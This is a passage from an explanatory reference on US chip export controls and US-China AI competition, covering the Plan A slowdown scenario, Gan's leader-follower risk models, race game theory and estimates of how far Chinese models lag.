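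Chinese resentment of the chip controls might explain why the agreements are so modest, but so might Trump's views. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi had little to lose by calling for coordination, since slower American progress would suit China, but his call suggests that the controls haven't put China off cooperation altogether.

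Defenders of the controls, including Anthropic, argue that a weaker rival is more willing to make a deal. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He thinks Chinese leaders currently believe that time is on their side, and that they might want a deal once they realised the American advantage in compute would keep them behind. But he guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want one, because it is ahead. A longer lead could therefore make China more open to a deal and the United States less open, so denying chips helps produce a deal only if there is a point at which both would sign.

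### What the critics would do instead

An agreement with China could be quite narrow, and the two countries could carry it out while still fighting over chips. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that the major powers already share four fears: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators cannot control. It suggests a common compute threshold for deciding which models need scrutiny, tests before release, and reports of serious incidents within about 72 hours.

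*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is far more ambitious. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation and not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

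1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Factories may sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check.
2. They locate the existing chips, mostly in data centres too large to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. The group estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips into data centres that the other side can audit.
4. They raise a shared ceiling on AI abilities together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. AI systems at that level spend years working on alignment under close guard.

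Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, though not the models' weights.

The obvious way to cheat is to hide the remaining 1.5% of chips. That would be about 69,000 chips if China had 4.6 million, the estimate for the end of 2025 in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of this relative size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo argues that if it took only two years, today's race would be even more dangerous than sceptics of this estimate believe. The declared data centres would hold about 66 times as many chips (98.5 ÷ 1.5), so without a deal they could presumably reach the same advantage within months.

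The deal could also collapse after years of chip production, leaving both countries able to race faster than before. Plan A therefore makes new data centres easy to destroy. Each country would hold kill switches for the other's chips, or the two would build in third countries, where either could seize the sites without attacking the other's home territory.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that the pause would be stable. Computing power and software techniques banned under the deal would accumulate through the 2030s. A project that broke the rules could use them all at once and perhaps reach superintelligence within a week, and anyone who feared this would be tempted to go first. Kill switches would help only if the other side noticed the violation and acted within that week.

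Plan A would replace the current American chip controls with joint licensing. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms, because companies would publish their methods, but the deal would lock in some of its advantage in compute.

Kokotajlo thinks China might sign because it could lose the race or because it might come to fear losing control of AI. The first reason means the plan still relies on the kind of advantage that the controls protect. This is in tension with his view that the controls have made cooperation less likely, though both could be true if the controls worsen relations now and strengthen the American position later. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Beijing would see a deal preserving an American advantage as containment.

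The plan's authors think it is unlikely to happen. 80,000 Hours reports that they give something like it a 5–20% chance, while Friedman puts their individual estimates at 3–15%. He also cites their estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Even if the plan went ahead, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

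Since publishing the scenario, he has come to think that it conceded too much by making American rules wait for a deal with China. He would now regulate American companies first and ask China to match the rules. If China raced ahead instead, he would negotiate a full agreement.

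## A worked model of a leader and a follower

Working through the dispute with numbers cannot settle it, because nobody has measured the risks involved, but it does show which disagreements count most.

### A simple calculation

The calculation that follows is this reference's own, and it is deliberately crude. Suppose two countries race to build a very powerful AI system, one of them gets there first, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Let *p* be the chance that an American developer wins, *h* the chance of catastrophe if it does, and *f* the chance of catastrophe if the foreign rival wins instead. Then

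total risk = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Now suppose that domestic rules remove a share *r* of the American risk but lower the chance of an American win by *d*. The total becomes

(*p* − *d*) × *h*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p* + *d*) × *f*

Subtracting this from the original total shows that the rules reduce risk when

*p* × *h* × *r* > *d* × (*f* − *h*(1 − *r*))

The left side is how much the rules reduce the danger from American AI. The right side is the increase in the rival's chance of winning, multiplied by how much worse its win would be than a win by a regulated American developer.

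This example sets *p* = 0.9, *r* = 0.25 and *f* = 0.4, so the United States will probably win, rules remove a quarter of the American risk, and a rival's win carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. If *h* is 0.2, the two sides are equal at *d* = 0.18, so the rules could cut the chance of an American win from 90% to 72% before they did more harm than good. If *h* is only 0.05, the two sides are equal at about *d* = 0.03, so a fall from 90% to 87% cancels the rules' benefit.

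Two people can therefore agree about China and about how well the rules work, but disagree about whether to have them, because one thinks American developers are already fairly safe. The testing and reporting rules that Scott Alexander assessed would shorten the United States' lead by days, which should hardly change *p*, so they are probably worth having at either value of *h*, though a cap on research might not be.

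If the rival and the United States are equally dangerous, *f* equals *h* and the condition simplifies to *p* > *d*. Any rule that leaves the Americans some chance of winning meets this condition. In this calculation, light regulation can be the safer choice only if the rival is more dangerous than American developers.

If chip denial raises *p* by *e* and changes nothing else, the total risk changes by *e* × (*h* − *f*), which is a reduction only if *f* is greater than *h*. With *h* at 0.2 and *f* at 0.4, raising *p* from 90% to 95% lowers the total from 22% to 21%. Domestic rules that did not reduce the US lead would lower it to 17.5%. Denial can reduce risk only slightly here because the United States was already likely to win.

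Defenders of denial also expect it to make American developers more careful. If it cut *h* from 20% to 19%, the risk would fall by about another point, as much as it falls from the better odds of winning. So a slight effect on American caution can matter as much as a noticeable effect on who wins.

The calculation leaves out time and treats the loser as harmless. But a follower close behind the leader also has dangerous systems and may carry on after the leader has finished.

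### Two countries, month by month

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes both. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. An index of capability runs from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end.

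The leader divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, half of the compute goes to capability research and 5% to safety, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Progress accelerates because better AI speeds up the research, so the leader needs about 15 months to reach the halfway point and three more to finish.

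Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects every later model as well as the current one. The danger in any month is

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*)

State hazard is the danger of using an AI system of a given capability, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system that nobody understands yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. At the full-speed share, a year of safety research adds 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies all later hazards by *e*^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

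Delay can therefore raise risk as well as lower it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) explains that a slower lab makes the same gains in capability but spends more months with dangerous systems. Its overall risk is lower only if it learns enough about safety in the extra time. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk.

The other main inputs are also assumptions. The 18 months, the follower's lag and a 75% chance of catastrophe for a leader at full speed all come from the worked example that the AI Futures Project made up to illustrate its pacing proposals. Gan calls the result a scenario, not an estimate. The comparisons between policies also depend on assumptions, but they are more informative than the percentages.

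### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

The follower in this model starts six months behind and, in line with the AI Futures Project's estimate, would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan accounts for the difference by splitting the follower's progress into its own research and copying:

follower's speed = *a* + *δG*

Here *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and *δ* is the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. If the leader halts, copying brings in less and less as the gap narrows, until the follower has only its own research left. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives

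catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*, where *u* = *δG* ÷ *a* at the moment the leader halts

and, if the follower had been keeping pace until then,

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

A follower that copies nothing has a *u* of almost zero, and its catch-up time equals the lead. For the catch-up time to be twice the lead, *u* has to be about 3.9, which means copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress. With the catch-up time still at 12 months, the share would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. In the full model, which lets research accelerate, the 80% figure becomes 81%. The share is calculated from the assumed lead and catch-up time, and nobody has observed it directly.

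Chip denial mostly reduces the follower's own research, while better security and measures against distillation reduce copying. Gan tries out both on a leader that pauses for safety research:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Longest pause without being overtaken | Risk with a 12-month pause | Risk with the longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12.0 months | 29% | 29% |
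| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 13.4 months | 28% | 24% |
| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 months | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Copies half as fast | 14.9 months | 15.2 months | 25% | 18% |

Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for tighter chip controls, adds only 1.3 months to the time the follower needs to catch up. It lowers the risk by 4.8 percentage points, but 3.7 of those come from the leader using the extra time to pause for longer. If the leader pauses for 12 months with or without the controls, they lower the risk by only about one percentage point.

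Halving copying does more than twice as much good. That supports Anthropic's and Abiri's emphasis on copying, though Gan does not estimate the cost or feasibility of either change. The two changes also overlap in practice, because distillation takes compute.

### What each policy does to the risk

The next table gives the chance of catastrophe under several policies the leader might adopt while the follower races. The first three columns of figures are based on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends when one of them completes the takeoff period. The last column is calculated without that assumption. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

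| Leader's policy | Global risk | Begins with the leader | Begins with the follower | Global risk if the follower carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute goes to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute serves customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| 25% safety floor, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
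| Compute floors: 5% capability research, 25% safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Research may use only older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

Critics of the current policy can point to the scenario in which both sides race at full speed. The risk of catastrophe is then 80%, of which the follower accounts for 13 points. A leader racing at full speed with no follower would still carry a 75% risk, so even perfect denial would lower the risk by only five points. The reduction is smaller than 13 points because in most of the cases where the follower would have caused a catastrophe, the leader would cause one later anyway, when it reaches the most dangerous stage.

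A 12-month pause greatly reduces the risk if the leader uses the time for safety. During the pause, the half of its compute that went to capability research moves to safety. By Gan's formulas, this more than doubles the rate of learning, and a year of it multiplies later hazards by about 0.11. The leader's compute also quadruples during the year, which doubles its research speed at any given capability when it restarts. The risk falls to 29%. If all the compute serves customers during the pause instead, the risk is 71%.

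Gan's model also provides evidence for chip denial. If the leader had no foreign rival and its companies acted together, they would put just 0.06% of their compute into capability research, and the risk would be 6%. With the follower in the race, a leader moving at that pace is overtaken after about 13.6 months. The best steady pace then uses 2.5% of compute for capability research and carries a 57% risk. So a rival adds only five percentage points to the risk when the leader is racing anyway, but it removes most of the safety that a patient leader could otherwise have had. This supports denial much more strongly as part of a plan to slow down than as a substitute for one.

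### When domestic rules backfire

Gan's strongest result for defenders of light regulation comes from the monthly risk ceiling, his version of the AI Futures Project's risk cap. When he ignores the follower, the ceiling lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%. When he includes the follower, the ceiling raises global risk from 80% to 97%.

This happens because most of the danger comes near the end. The ceiling hardly affects the leader in the early months, then holds it back when its systems are most capable. The follower nearly catches up then, and for months the world has two sets of very dangerous systems instead of one. The follower's contribution to the risk rises from 13 points to 47. A rule that lets companies use only older models for research has a milder form of the same fault. Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period and cut the risk to 41%.

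The result contradicts the AI Futures Project, which prefers a well-run risk cap to compute floors because the cap slows companies late, when AI can do much of the safety work. Gan's main scenario excludes this benefit by assuming that a month of safety research yields the same amount of knowledge however strong the AI helping with it is. If stronger AI makes safety research much more productive, slowing companies late would look better than it does in the table.

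Gan's ceiling also appears fairly loose. At a steady 1% a month, the cap in the AI Futures Project's example, a 65% risk would take almost nine years to build up. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* studies a ceiling close to 1% for a single lab, and replaces the rival with a rule that no advance may come more than 12 months late. The lab does its safety research first and then repeats its normal development path, which takes a smaller share of its compute because the total has grown. This lowers the risk to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. A ceiling can be very effective if it makes a lab learn before it advances, but disastrous if it stops the lab near the top with a rival close behind.

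The safety floor may be the most interesting row for the argument about light regulation. It takes compute from customers and none from capability research, so the leader doesn't slow down, yet the risk still falls from 80% to 57%. In the simple calculation, this is a rule with a *d* of zero, which is always worthwhile. It does cost the companies revenue, however. Gan treats the growth of compute as fixed, but a company with fewer paying customers might buy fewer chips and lose some of its lead.

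### If the follower carries on

All of these comparisons assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. Gan suggests that the winner might use its AI for some defensive intervention that ends the risk from the other side. This is a large assumption, because it gives the winner something close to the dominance that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt a small lead would bring.

Without it, the follower still completes its own takeoff period, and a full-speed race carries a 99% risk. The leader's 12-month pause, so effective before, only lowers this to 94%, because the follower then goes through its takeoff without the same caution.

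This makes denial look much more valuable. Removing the follower would now save 24 points, the difference between 99% and 75%. But that gain requires stopping the follower for good, or at least until it becomes safer. Chip controls that delay it by a few months would mostly postpone the danger.

In Gan's model, much of the follower's risk comes from the assumption that it learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the follower learned equally fast, the leader's pause would leave global risk at 62% instead of 94%. If the follower kept its slow programme but adopted half of the leader's progress, the risk would be 47%. With compute floors that leave 7.7% for capability research, the same sharing lowers the risk from 90% to 35%. Sharing helps far less in a full-speed race, where the risk stays at 94% because the leader has not learned enough to be worth copying. These figures support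 Rendall and colleagues' suggestion that the United States share what it learns about alignment, as long as the follower would use it.

### When an agreement could hold

If both countries pause, neither loses ground to the other. In Gan's scenario, a mutual 24-month pause with safety research lowers the risk to 7%, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3%. If both countries must finish their own takeoff periods before the danger ends, the risk with a 24-month pause is 79%.

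The difficulty with a joint pause is that either country could cheat. Gan gives each country a score of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both advance, 3.2 if it secretly advances while the other pauses, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other secretly advances. He acknowledges that no evidence guides these scores. Without monitoring, each country scores higher by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance.

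Monitoring can change this. Suppose that inspectors would expose a secret project at an average rate of *m* times a month, and that exposure brings back the open race. The other country must learn of the project within its response window, *w*, the time it has before an answer would come too late. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ *w* = 0.383 ÷ *w*

But inspections also lower each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from a mutual pause instead of a race. So *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or roughly 6.9 months.

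At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, the follower's catch-up time. It shrinks because both countries keep adding chips while their AI stands still, so a secret project that began later could move faster. Catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. It drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the two countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A verified promise that the follower will match the leader's safety research extends the agreement to month 25.5. The pause in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is meant to last five years, so it would need cheaper monitoring, controls on the growth of compute, or something else that makes the agreement last longer.

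At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would catch a secret project in time in only 32% of cases. That is enough to deter a government with these scores from cheating, but a government that cheated anyway would probably not be caught in time.

The model gives some support to Anthropic's claim that a lead helps diplomacy. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the standard monitoring cost no agreement could begin. A compute advantage keeps an agreement possible. But a follower that expects to lose a renewed race gains less by cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. If the leader would win 60% of the control in such a race instead of 50%, the agreement lasts until month 2.9 instead of month 18.9. Gan varies the compute advantage and the expected shares of control separately and does not say how much an extra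 month of lead would change those shares, so denying chips could help or hurt the chances of a lasting agreement.

The leader must also be willing to resume racing if the follower breaches the agreement. The scores above are based on risks lower than the 80% risk of the full-speed race. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by racing, and the follower knows this. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4.

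### With less danger, or more time

Someone who finds a 75% risk absurd can still use the model, because Gan also runs a case in which the leader alone carries a 25% risk. A race then carries a 28% risk, so removing the follower lowers the risk by three percentage points. As the critics observed, most of the risk in a race still comes from the leader, provided the first arrival ends the race.

The case for an agreement gets weaker, though, because it has less danger to remove. The two countries could keep to an agreement for only the first few days at the standard monitoring cost, and for about five months at half that cost.

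If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the risk from a race rises only from 80% to 87%, partly because dangerous systems are around for longer. The deadline for an agreement hardly changes, falling at month 19.1. But the leader's best unilateral pause leaves a 49% risk instead of 29%, and should begin in about month 15 rather than immediately.

A more serious limitation is that the follower does not react in most of these simulations. It keeps to a fixed path, with the same safety programme, whether the leader races, pauses or cuts off its chips. It can choose only in the agreement game, and only between pausing and advancing.

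### Models in which rivals respond

Earlier models of AI races treat time more simply but let each side adjust its safety to the other's. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions, and the highest score wins. When everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety level equals its capability lead divided by "enmity", a measure of how much each team would hate to see another succeed, up to a maximum of 1, where the AI is completely safe. A leader that is 0.3 ahead with an enmity of 0.5 would have a 60% chance of avoiding disaster. In this model, a larger lead makes the leader safer without any law, as the lead argument claims. But if denying chips doubled both the lead and the enmity, safety would not improve.

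*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so the more capable country will probably win but might not. In its model, races are more dangerous when a small advantage is more likely to decide them. They are also more dangerous when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, because each country then bears the burden of precautions whose benefit depends partly on the other country's precautions. This is another reason to doubt results from models that treat the loser as harmless, including the simple calculation above.

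*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents the model closest to chip policy. Developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety, and a government can make compute cheaper for one of them. If the discount is large enough, rivals can no longer compete, and the favoured developer can spend enough on safety to make the risk of disaster as low as it chooses. A modest discount can make things worse because it intensifies competition without ending it. Favouring a developer that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often reduces safety too. Chip denial makes compute scarcer for the rival instead of cheaper for the favoured developer, but partial denial could plausibly make things worse in the same way as a modest discount.

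Jensen and colleagues add that their result for large discounts depends on developers caring only about winning. A company that also values better AI for its own sake, or for what customers will pay, would keep improving performance after its foreign rival dropped out. A company with domestic competitors might do the same. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model that problem separately in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*.

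More recent papers disagree about whether fear of disaster holds rivals back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. The firms race if going past the safe level carries only a small risk. If the risk is high, racing is no longer stable. The firm that is behind still hurries, but the leader goes some distance past the safe level and then waits. Fudenberg and Koh think this may also apply to the United States and China. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress.

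*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes nearly the opposite, that greater shared risk widens the range of conditions in which rational competitors race. The results probably differ because the winner in this paper's model takes almost everything, so holding back means losing, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep earning while they wait and can start again at any time. A government's choice between the models will depend on whether it thinks first place brings lasting dominance.

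Being behind may itself make a country reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a follower with little hope of winning does not gamble on risky technology, but a capable and very hostile follower will cut corners to get ahead. In that second case, the shared danger falls if the follower catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links being behind to recklessness, although the finding came from exploratory analysis of a short, artificial race in which the risks were not shared.

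If that is right, *f* in the simple calculation can change. Raising the chance of an American win from 90% to 95% lowered the total risk from 22% to 21%. But if being held back also made the rival more reckless, raising *f* from 40% to 60%, the total would return to 22%, leaving no reduction in risk from denial.

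## How large a lead the chip controls have bought

Gan's scenarios put the follower six months behind the leader. In 2026, estimates of the real American lead over China ranged from less than two months to about eight months. They differed mostly because they used different tests to measure different abilities. The chip controls can explain only part of the lead, and nobody has been able to measure how much.

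### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most recent estimate is about three months. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The first publicly available closed model to reach its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time, was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier.

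This number rises by one every day until a better open-weight model comes out. It was 64 when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. But *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, so the gap was only 52 days when customers could first use it.

The gap looks wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its index of cyber ability, six to seven months behind closed models. Epoch published this a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, so the two estimates differ in date as well as subject.

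Other groups measured the gap earlier in the year. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and its July assessment covered GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models' hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared Kimi K3 with American models on two general indexes. The Artificial Analysis index gives a lot of weight to short coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's accounts for how hard each test is.

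| Source | Chinese model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | General (Artificial Analysis) | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | General (Epoch) | 4.4–5.3 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | about 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |

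The measured lead can depend more on the choice of test than on the choice of model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI estimated eight months because it included private tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of hard science questions, close to the 96% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on a private set of abstract puzzles it scored only 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

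Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model would handle something new. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results. That makes its longer estimates more convincing than the shortest ones. It has not published a comparable figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, however.

Most of these estimates cover only models with public weights, and Anthropic believes that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models closed. Epoch AI's series comparing the two countries comes closest to an estimate for all Chinese models, because it includes both open and closed ones. In that series, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Willison reports that in October only Claude Opus 5.5 scored above Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's main index, so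 a closed Chinese model would not have changed the estimated lead much then, at least among models on sale.

Outsiders can't measure models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February, according to scaling01, but the public didn't get a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, until 9 June. A comparison of public models during those three and a half months would have left out Mythos Preview. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than the lead between public models.

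For catastrophic risk, the lead in dangerous abilities matters more than the lead in general ones. AISI found that the gap in cyber abilities, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July still showed a large difference in skill. Kimi scored 32.2% on developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

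However, a model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that had been published but not yet sent to Firefox users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

### How long would China take to catch up?

All these figures measure past gaps. In July, scaling01 also forecast when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, with central estimates of about nine to eleven months after its April launch. The forecast gap is longer because Mythos was an unusually large step forward.

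The forecast differs slightly from the catch-up time in Gan's model, which assumes the leader stops. Chinese developers could go on learning from new American models, which would help them get there sooner. The forecast may also have been too long. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates only one point below Mythos on Epoch's index. If both indexes are right, China needed about six and a half months. Kimi's score on the Progress Index could be too high, though, as its score on the other Artificial Analysis index seems to have been.

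### A large gap in compute

China is much further behind in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The measure is total processing performance, which BIS also uses. The comparison leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips, which add to the American advantage, and those of Huawei's Chinese competitors.

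Chinese developers also get chips from Nvidia, so Huawei's output is a poor measure of what they can use. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Epoch puts this at about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, which implies that China had around two million H100-equivalents in total, or 9% of the world's compute.

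The Institute for Progress estimates an American compute advantage of about ten to one, which is compatible with a lead of only a few months. A company needs enough chips to train one very good model, not as many as the whole United States has. The smuggled chips alone were comparable to all those that the American developer xAI had at the time. American compute is also divided among several rival companies, which repeat much of each other's work.

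A follower can also get more out of each chip because it knows roughly what works, while the leader has to use chips on experiments that fail.

Benchmarks also don't measure the full advantage of having more compute. If two countries have equally capable models, the one that can run ten times as many copies is still ahead. That difference could become very important once AI systems do most of the research.

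### Smuggling and renting

Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had been smuggled, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000. The combined 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

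SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reports a higher figure, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). The gigawatts measure the power the chips draw. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more computing per kilowatt, so the equivalent in H100s could be higher.

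The figure comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, which tracks the production and destination of every AI chip. It excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. Outsiders cannot check the model, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites public trade statistics that support it. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the first country a server goes to, while China records where it was made, so a server shipped through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

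Some of these are ordinary servers that China may buy freely. But those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public data at $11 billion or more in 2026. The trade figures are good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they do not confirm the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

Renting was easier, because it was generally legal until November. Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. Smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

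Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, rented chips to Alibaba and may also have smuggled some. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company and could not find about 50,000 of them, but later said it had identified "substantially" all. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Legal sales have been small by comparison. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States began allowing their sale in December 2025. Their combined computing power is about 2% of what China already had. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) predicted that the sales would help Chinese developers make up for their shortage in the short term.

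### Copying without the chips

Distillation lets a developer benefit from the compute its rival has used. This clearly happens, but nobody outside the companies knows how much it contributes.

Events in the autumn of 2026 offered a rough test of whether Chinese progress depended on distilling American models. American developers strengthened their defences against distillation after Kimi K3 came out in July, and for more than two months Chinese companies released only smaller, faster models. Some people took this as proof of dependence. Then Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘宗明 (She Zongming, 2026) treats it as a clear counterexample. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had already denied that K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture.

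Raschka's figures partly support this reading. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, so the gap shrank after the defences were in place. But Moonshot could have collected American outputs before July or found a way around the defences, and one model is too little evidence to tell whether it did.

Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since about the autumn of 2025. scaling01 considers distillation one possible reason. He also suggests that catching up is easier, that Chinese companies train for the abilities these public tests measure, and that he may have picked two companies whose bets happened to pay off.

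Efficiency also helps Chinese developers keep up. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the chip shortage probably encouraged many of the efficiency techniques these developers later published. But efficiency cannot fully replace chips because, as Anthropic points out, finding such techniques also takes compute.

### What would the gap be without the controls?

Measuring the effect of the controls requires comparing the present lead with what it would be if China could buy any chip it wanted. That hypothetical lead can't be observed, and the usual substitutes for it are weak.

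One baseline would be the gap between the US and China before the controls began. But the controls date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so modern chatbots have hardly existed without them. Epoch's comparison of the two countries starts in 2023.

Chinese executives say the controls hurt. According to Anthropic, several have named the shortage of compute as a main constraint on their models and worried that China would fall further behind. One called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". These executives know their own businesses, but they want more chips, which gives them a reason to stress the shortage. Chinese officials tend to call the controls futile and have a reason to play the shortage down. An executive can also be right that more chips would help a great deal without knowing how many months they would save.

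Companies' behavior is better evidence. Dealers in China may charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price for a smuggled server, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese developers have gone to Malaysia to train their best models. Companies would not accept that expense and trouble if Chinese chips were nearly as good. The controls therefore make training more expensive, but the most important training runs have often gone ahead on American chips anyway. The United States has gained its present lead from controls with large gaps.

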